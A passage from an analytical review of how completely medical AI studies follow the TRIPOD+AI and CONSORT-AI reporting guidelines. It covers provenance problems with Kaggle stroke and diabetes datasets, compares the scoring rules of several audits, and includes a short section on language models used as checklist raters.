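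They also found that authors often did not fully describe missing data, the timing of predictors or the tuning of settings. Timing is especially important in intensive care, where treatment data from late in the stay can reveal the outcome, as antibiotic orders did in Epic's sepsis model. A reader can't rule this out unless the paper states when the predictions were made and which data were available then.

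In the sepsis review, nine studies gave enough figures for 17 comparisons between a machine-learning model and a standard severity score, such as APACHE II, which doctors use to grade how ill a patient is. The median claimed gain in AUROC over the severity score was 0.108 (range −0.013 to 0.203), about two and a half times the median in Feng's audit.

Mazza and colleagues made the comparison stricter by choosing the best-performing score in each group of patients. But these established scores have fixed weights, and many were developed decades before the data were collected. Refitting the same inputs to each study's own patients would probably remove part of the gain, as it did in the biomarker study described earlier. Most of the studies didn't report the uncertainty of the difference in performance, so the reviewers couldn't combine the 17 results into a single estimate.

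The gaps may be wider in some fields. In a review of joint replacement research, *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, Yapıcı (2026) could confirm a calibration assessment in only 27 of 172 AI papers and a patient or workflow benefit in 8. The counts are minimums from a single reviewer and are not TRIPOD scores. Some of the papers covered tasks for which calibration matters less, such as recognising an implant on an X-ray.

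Yapıcı also judged external validation more strictly than most reviewers do, counting it only if researchers tested the unchanged model at another site. Of 150 papers, 27 met this standard, and 12 of those concerned the same commercial planning program. Eight other papers used the term "external validation" for something else, and a reviewer who went by the wording alone would count them too.

### Whether TRIPOD changed practice

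The most direct evidence comes from a before-and-after study of seven leading general medical journals, which Andaur Navarro and colleagues cite. Prediction model papers in those journals reported 74% of items before TRIPOD and 76% after. The study covered only regression models.

The 2-point change is disappointing, but the study was a difficult test for the guideline. Papers in these journals were already well reported by the field's standards, so there was less room for improvement than elsewhere. Authors also need time to learn about a guideline, and many papers published soon after January 2015 were probably written before TRIPOD came out. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show how reporting would have changed without TRIPOD.

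Adherence was also low in other journals. It averaged 44% in a sample of 146 papers on regression models published in high-impact journals in 2014, the year before TRIPOD, and 39% in the machine-learning papers of 2018 and 2019. The samples differ in their methods and journals, so these figures are not evidence of a decline, or of progress. *Trends in the conduct and reporting of clinical prediction model development* looked at models built from electronic health records between 2009 and 2019. Authors often failed to define clearly what they were predicting or to present the final model in full, and this improved little or not at all over the decade.

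One likely reason is that few authors used the guideline. Only 5 of the 152 machine-learning papers from 2018 and 2019 mentioned following TRIPOD. Of the 53 covid-19 papers, 16 mentioned following it, but only seven came with a completed checklist, and four appeared in journals that recommended TRIPOD to authors. A survey cited by Partheniadis and colleagues found that about a fifth of leading medical journals mention TRIPOD in their instructions to authors. It is therefore hard to tell whether the checklist is ineffective or mostly unused.

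It is too early to judge TRIPOD+AI. Of the 19 spinal injury papers, 13 appeared in 2024 or 2025, and none of those 13 justified its sample size, but authors probably finished many of them before the guideline came out. Feng's audit found that decision analysis became more common in recent papers on models that combine several kinds of data, but there is little reason to credit TRIPOD+AI for the increase, because it mentions net benefit only as an example.

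A better test would score papers from before and after April 2024 with the same tool, and compare journals that enforce the checklist with journals that don't. The 2026 scoring tool makes this feasible. Journals that enforce a checklist may also have stricter editors and better submissions, though, which could also explain a difference in scores.

### Datasets of unknown origin

Reviewers scoring a paper normally trust its description of the data. Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) show in *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance* that this trust can be badly misplaced. They examined two popular datasets, on stroke and diabetes, from Kaggle, a website where anyone can upload data for others to practise on.

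They checked both datasets against nine TRIPOD+AI items on where data come from. They found no information on when, where, why or how anyone had collected the data, and couldn't verify that either dataset was authentic. They found 125 published studies that had nevertheless used the two datasets to build prediction models. Three of the models showed signs of use in clinical practice, one was cited in a patent for a medical device, and 86 review articles cited the models.

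Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* (2026) reports that the datasets contained thousands of duplicated patient records and very few missing values, which is unusual for real hospital data. Some authors attributed the stroke data to clinics in Bangladesh, others to volunteers or to health records from the consulting firm McKinsey.

Duplicate records can create a gain even if the data are otherwise sound, because a random split puts copies in both the training and test sets. This leak favours flexible methods such as random forests, so removing the duplicates could eliminate their lead over logistic regression.

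A good adherence score would not reveal this, because every item counts equally. A paper that reported all of TRIPOD+AI's 52 subitems except the nine on the origin of its data would score 83%. In the audit of papers from 2018 and 2019, the source of the data was the best-reported item, but reviewers had no reason to check whether the source was genuine.

The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets* reports that 67% of the stroke papers and 80% of the diabetes papers made practical recommendations. Eleven models were turned into computer or phone tools, and two stroke calculators were still online when the study came out.

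When the researchers raised concerns about one paper, its corresponding author replied that 25 other articles had used the same data. Retraction Watch reports that the journal later retracted the paper because the authors couldn't establish the data's origin or accuracy. By July 2026, journals had retracted seven papers, according to QUT (2026), the Australian university where several of the researchers work.

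Kaggle says that users report the origin of their own uploads, that the datasets don't breach its terms, and that synthetic data are legitimate for benchmarking but not as primary evidence for medical research. That is reasonable for a practice site, but it leaves the checking to authors and journals. Gibson and colleagues want journals and repositories to require authors to report data provenance. This would be more useful than another general call for transparency, since an editor can check the nine items in a few minutes and reject a paper that doesn't report them.

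Public datasets have other problems even when the source of the data is known. In kidney disease, *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* found that 60 of 169 AI studies used the same public set of 400 cases or a copy of it. All 60 classified whether patients already had the disease, rather than predicting who would develop it. In the sepsis review, 69 of 75 studies used versions of the same American intensive-care database, MIMIC.

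Repeated use of a dataset makes a claimed gain harder to interpret, even when the data are real. When 60 teams test models on the same 400 patients, the best published result will be partly luck, just as the best of ten variants from one team is. A careful new team that compares its single result with that record may find no gain.

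## Audits of randomised trials against CONSORT-AI

Audit results vary even more for AI trials than for prediction models. In one large review, the median trial met 90% of the checklist items. In another, authors fully reported 49% of the applicable items. The two teams used different scoring methods and looked at different kinds of trial. Both found that most authors don't properly identify the version of the AI system or explain how others could obtain it.

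### Trials published after the guideline

The earliest of these audits, *Randomized Clinical Trials of Machine Learning Interventions in Health Care* (Plana, Shung and colleagues, 2022), scored 41 trials published up to October 2021. It came too soon to test CONSORT-AI's influence, because most of the trials were already in print or under review when the guideline appeared in September 2020. The audit used the 11 CONSORT-AI items that add something new to CONSORT and left out the three that only elaborate on it. No trial met all 11 items, and 13 met at least eight. Thirty-eight of the 41 lacked an account of how poor or missing input data were handled, and 38 lacked an analysis of the system's errors.

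Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024), in *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, made the first broad measurement of how closely trials followed CONSORT-AI after its publication. They looked for trials published between September 2020 and September 2022, excluded those submitted before the guideline came out, and were left with 65. The most common systems marked suspicious areas during endoscopy (13 trials) or enhanced medical images (11). Seven trials tested chatbots.

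The reviewers scored each trial on the 14 AI items and on the 37 items and sub-items of CONSORT 2010. The median trial complied with 90% of all 51 items (interquartile range 77% to 94%) and with 86% of the AI items. One of the two people who scored the AI items was the lead author of CONSORT-AI, so the team probably knew what the items were meant to cover.

A score of 86% means that the median trial met 12 of the 14 AI items. However, only 20% of trials met the item on the algorithm's version, and 42% met the one on access to the system or its code. Another team needs this information to test the same system and check the gain. The score gives these two items the same weight as the easiest ones, such as stating what the system is for.

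Trials also often failed to meet some general items. Only 31% met the item on access to the full protocol, and 51% met the item on who generated the random sequence and assigned patients to groups. For a reader checking a claimed gain, a missing protocol may be worse than a missing version number, because without the protocol the reader can't check whether the authors changed the main outcome after seeing the results.

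### Trials in primary care

Zhong, Zhu and Huang (2025), in *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care*, scored 19 trials published up to November 2024, marking each of the 14 items yes or no. The trials adequately reported 172 of 266 items, or 65% (95% confidence interval 59% to 70%). Two trials reported how they handled poor input data, two reported an error analysis and three covered access to the system. Twelve trials (63%) reported the AI version, a larger share than in the earlier review, but with so few trials the confidence interval runs from 38% to 84%.

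Zhong and colleagues also scored 21 trial protocols against SPIRIT-AI, the companion guideline, and found similar gaps. Two covered the handling of poor input data, and five gave a plan for analysing errors or a reason for not having one. Some omissions in trial reports therefore probably begin at the planning stage.

The review found no sign that trials with positive results had better reporting, though a comparison of 11 positive trials with eight negative ones could detect only a very large difference. It also can't show whether large language models make reporting harder, because its count of trials using them, eight of 19, seems too high. Nine of the 19 appeared in 2022 or earlier, and several of the later ones tested polyp detectors or alerts based on electrocardiograms. The category probably includes older kinds of chatbot.

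### Trials of generative AI

The review by Ko and colleagues, published in October 2026, covers 74 reports of 73 trials with 24,150 participants. The number of reports rose from two in 2023 to 39 in 2025, with another 25 in about the first three months of 2026. Half of the 74 reports came from Asia. The system gave medical information to patients or the public in 33 reports, offered mental health support in 14, supported clinical decisions in 14 and helped with documentation in 12. Seventeen reports used written cases or standardised scenarios instead of real patients, as the GPT-4 trial described earlier did.

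No validated tool exists for scoring reports against CONSORT-AI, so Ko and colleagues made their own. They wrote a separate question for each statement in the guideline and its explanatory text about what a report "should" contain. The item on poor input data became eight questions, including how much data was poor or missing, how the team identified it and what happened to the patient's care. An item counted as reported only if the paper answered every question that applied. The reviewers excluded items that didn't apply from the calculation.

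Under this rule, the trial reports fully met 500 of 1,027 applicable items (49%). Seventeen of 74 reports (23.0%) met the item on the algorithm version, and 3 of 73 (4.1%) met the item on eligibility criteria for input data. The item on poor-quality input data applied to 72 reports, and none met it.

### The same items under different rules

These are the shares of trials that met each item in the three reviews:

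| CONSORT-AI item | AI trials, 2020–2022 (65) | Primary care trials (19) | Generative AI reports (74) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a,b (i) Use and type of AI, in title or abstract | 89% | 84% | 86.5% |
| 1a,b (ii) Intended use, in title or abstract | 100% | 100% | 98.6% |
| 2a (i) Place in care and intended users | 98% | 100% | 79.7% |
| 4a (i) Eligibility of patients | 98% | 95% | 89.2% |
| 4a (ii) Eligibility of input data | 74% | 26% | 4.1% |
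| 4b Integration at the site | 98% | 100% | 28.4% |
| 5 (i) Version | 20% | 63% | 23.0% |
| 5 (ii) How the team obtained input data | 97% | 68% | 12.2% |
| 5 (iii) Handling of poor input data | 63% | 11% | 0% |
| 5 (iv) Human involvement with input data | 97% | 79% | 33.8% |
| 5 (v) Output | 100% | 79% | 94.6% |
| 5 (vi) Role of the output in decisions | 100% | 74% | 51.5% |
| 19 Performance errors | 77% | 11% | 36.5% |
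| 25 Access to the system or code | 42% | 16% | 41.9% |

Much of the gap between the first and last columns could come from differences in scoring rules rather than worse reporting in chatbot trials. Martindale and colleagues also required a paper to cover every component of an item, but they counted an item as met if it didn't apply to the trial, and they didn't require the abstract to state the type of model. They don't seem to have divided the items as finely as Ko and colleagues did.

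As in the TRIPOD audits, an all-or-nothing rule lowers the scores of items with several parts. Ko and colleagues recalculated adherence as the average share of questions that a paper answered. Two items with three questions each rose sharply: how the team obtained input data, from 12.2% to 46.2%, and human involvement, from 33.8% to 68.7%. If each answer on input data independently had a 46.2% chance of appearing, all three would appear in about 10% of papers. The same calculation for human involvement gives 32%. Both estimates are close to the all-or-nothing scores, so the scoring rule accounts for almost all of the gap in these two items. The item on poor input data stayed low, at 5.3%, so strict scoring doesn't explain that result.

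The older review's table combines items that don't apply with items that authors reported, which could make a large difference to its results. The 63% for poor input data corresponds to 41 of 65 trials. The reviewers found this item hard to apply to endoscopy software, which may automatically discard video it can't process. If they marked all 13 endoscopy trials as "not applicable", authors reported the item in 28 of the other 52, or 54%. For performance errors, about 41 of the 65 trials would have to be "not applicable" for the true rate to be as low as the 36.5% in the generative AI review. That seems like a lot, so the two teams probably also disagreed about what counts as reporting performance errors.

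The same rule would have made almost no difference in the generative AI review, because the reviewers marked only nine of 1,036 ratings as "not applicable". Counting those nine as met would raise the total from 48.7% to 49.1%.

Reporting of the output's role in decisions varied with the tool's intended users. Ko and colleagues found that all 23 reports on tools for clinicians met this item in full, the same 100% as in the older review, but only 6 of the 38 reports on tools for patients or the public did. The item includes the training or instructions users received for interpreting the output, which reports of chatbot trials often left out. This information matters because a patient usually needs more help than a doctor to recognise a wrong answer.

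About 15 of the 65 trials in the older review tested tools for patients, such as chatbots and lifestyle advice. If Ko and colleagues had scored a set with that mix under their own rule, passing 16% of those 15 trials and all 50 others, the item would have scored about 81%. The mix of trials therefore accounts for roughly 29 of the 48 points between their actual 51.5% and the older review's 100%. The remaining 19 points come from stricter scoring or from differences in the papers themselves, and the published figures can't separate those two.

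The scoring rule can't explain much of the result for access to the system or code, because Ko and colleagues asked only one question about it. The reporting rate for this item was 42% in both reviews, so most trial reports probably don't cover access. The rate for the version item is less clear. It was 20% and 23% in two reviews, but the primary care reviewers found a version in 63% of trials, perhaps because they accepted a product name where the others wanted more. Ko and colleagues, for instance, gave partial credit to a paper that said only "GPT-4".

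This evidence does not show whether reporting has improved or worsened since CONSORT-AI appeared. Neither large review found a significant trend over time within its set of trials. The most direct test would be for one team to score both sets using the same questions.

### Items that authors skip and items that don't fit

Ko and colleagues argue that some items are poorly reported because authors neglect them, which wider use of the existing guideline would fix, and others because they don't suit generative AI, which calls for revising it. They separated the two largely by comparing the nine reports that cited CONSORT-AI with the 65 that didn't. Reports that cited it did significantly better on human involvement and access, so Ko and colleagues attribute the low scores on those items to neglect. The two groups didn't differ significantly on input data, version and integration at the site,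 so Ko and colleagues conclude that enforcing the guideline wouldn't be enough for those items.

Nine reports are too few for that second inference. If 13 of the 65 other reports (20%) met an item, at least five of the nine citing reports would have to meet it for the difference to be statistically significant. Even if citing the guideline raised the rate from 20% to 50%, five or more of the nine would meet the item only half the time. The correction that Ko and colleagues made for testing many items makes a significant result even less likely. No comparison was possible for poor input data, because none of the reports covered it.

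Chatbots' free-text input does not fully explain the low scores, because trials of scans and endoscopy video also scored poorly when chatbots were rare. Of the 41 trials that Plana and colleagues examined, 38 did not report how they handled poor-quality input data. Only 20% of the 2020–2022 trials reported the AI system's version, though developers could easily have given most of these systems a version number. Neglect alone can therefore produce scores this low, although many of the earliest trials were reported before the guideline was available.

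A poor score can also come from an unclear checklist item rather than a new technology. Martindale and colleagues disagreed among themselves several times about whether a paper was describing which input data were eligible or how the trial team later handled poor data. They suggest the guideline should explain the difference better.

The items can be sorted more simply by whether a sentence or two would have met them. A short statement would clearly have met the item on integrating the AI at the trial site. A team using ChatGPT could write that participants needed a phone and an internet connection, but only 5 of 37 reports on off-the-shelf products fully described the setup, compared with 12 of 32 on customised systems. Ko and colleagues suggest that researchers think everyone already knows how ChatGPT works, in which case they left out the description through neglect.

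Trials can also meet the CONSORT-AI item on performance errors without analysing them, by explaining why they did no analysis. Martindale and colleagues found it hard to say what an error would be in, for example, therapy delivered by software, where a bad reply may be subtle. But according to Liu and colleagues, who developed CONSORT-AI, investigators decide what counts as an error, and a team that couldn't define one could have given that as its reason for doing no analysis.

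The item on how the team obtained input data is harder to interpret, partly because of how Ko and colleagues scored it. They gave full credit only when the researchers controlled the input, for instance by using a template or having staff check the text before submitting it. They scored trials in which participants typed freely as not reporting the item, though "participants typed whatever they wanted" may be a complete description of the input. The 12.2% therefore partly reflects how many trials restricted what users could type, a design choice that a reporting guideline isn't supposed to judge.

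The strongest argument that CONSORT-AI fits chatbot trials poorly concerns its item on handling poor input data. As described earlier, a bad question is hard to define in advance, and every turn of a conversation also produces new text that nobody has screened. Even the reports that cited the guideline failed the item. Ko and colleagues also propose that the item cover text users shouldn't submit, such as identifiable patient records typed into a public chatbot. That would help protect privacy, but it is a new requirement and doesn't explain why authors failed the existing one.

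The distinction is a good one, but on the current evidence, neglect explains more of the low scores than Ko and colleagues suggest. Their strongest argument for revision is that no item covers information such as the system prompt, and that argument doesn't depend on the scores.

### Whether citing or requiring the guideline helps

Both large reviews found better reporting in trials that mentioned CONSORT-AI. In the older review, median compliance with all 51 items was 96% in the 10 trials that reported using CONSORT-AI, 92% in the 9 that used only CONSORT 2010 and 84% in the 41 that mentioned no guideline. In the generative AI review, reports that cited CONSORT-AI met 64.0% of the applicable AI items (about 9 of 14), compared with 46.6% (about 6.5) for the others.

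Authors who look up a guideline may be more careful anyway, so these differences probably overstate its effect. Citing the guideline also does not guarantee complete reporting, since the reports that cited it in the newer review still missed a third of the items. *Describing the landscape of nutrition- and diet-related randomized controlled trials* reaches a similar conclusion about reporting guidelines for nutrition trials, both when authors cite them and when journals endorse them.

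There is even less evidence on whether journal requirements improve reporting. The 65 trials in the older review appeared in 52 journals. Two of these, *The Lancet Digital Health* and *The Lancet Gastroenterology*, required CONSORT-AI, and a third, *Ophthalmology Science*, recommended it. Only two trials appeared in a journal that required it, and they were the only trials in the review to meet every item. If the two perfect scores had fallen at random among the 65 trials, the chance of this match would be about 1 in 2,000, so it is unlikely to be a coincidence. The requirement may explain it, but these journals may also attract better-organised teams or edit papers more thoroughly, and two trials are too few to show which explanation is right.

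The median trial met 86% of the AI items in journals that required CONSORT 2010 and 79% in journals that required no guideline, a difference of one item out of 14. CONSORT 2010 has no items about AI, so requiring it can hardly have taught authors to describe an algorithm. Some journals also direct authors to the EQUATOR Network's catalogue, where they could find CONSORT-AI, but stricter editors or more experienced authors seem a more likely explanation. The same factors could explain part of the apparent benefit of requiring CONSORT-AI.

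Few authors or journals have taken up CONSORT-AI. Ten of 65 trials in the older review reported using it (15%), and 9 of 74 reports in the newer one cited it (12%). In both reviews, just over 60% of papers named no reporting guideline. Among 100 neurology journals surveyed in *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals*, 97 mentioned AI in their instructions to authors, but only one endorsed a reporting guideline for AI studies, requiring both CONSORT-AI and SPIRIT-AI. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Endorsement of artificial intelligence guidelines across leading endocrinology journals*, likewise found one journal in 100 that required a specific reporting guideline. Journals' rules on AI mostly cover whether authors may use it to write their papers.

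Martindale and colleagues propose that authors enter their study type in the submission system, which would then supply the right checklist automatically. A publisher could test this by sending the checklist to a random half of eligible submissions. Unlike these audits, that test would separate the effect of the guideline from the effect of careful authors and strict editors.

### Language models as checklist raters

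Scoring trials by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using language models. Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials*, used six models to apply the 11 new CONSORT-AI items to the 41 trials that Plana and colleagues had scored. The best model, a GPT-4 version from early 2024, matched the published ratings on 86.5% of items and Luo and colleagues' own ratings on 81.6%. The worst matched them on 61.9% and 63.0%.

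Those figures should also be compared with a baseline. For poor input data and performance errors, the published rating was "not reported" in 93% of trials, so a rater who always answered "no" would agree with it 93% of the time. The human ratings were also an imperfect standard, since Cohen's kappa between the two sets was 0.65, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The six models matched the human ratings only 48.8% of the time on average when judging whether authors had stated which input data were eligible. This is one of the two items that human reviewers had trouble telling apart in the 2024 review.
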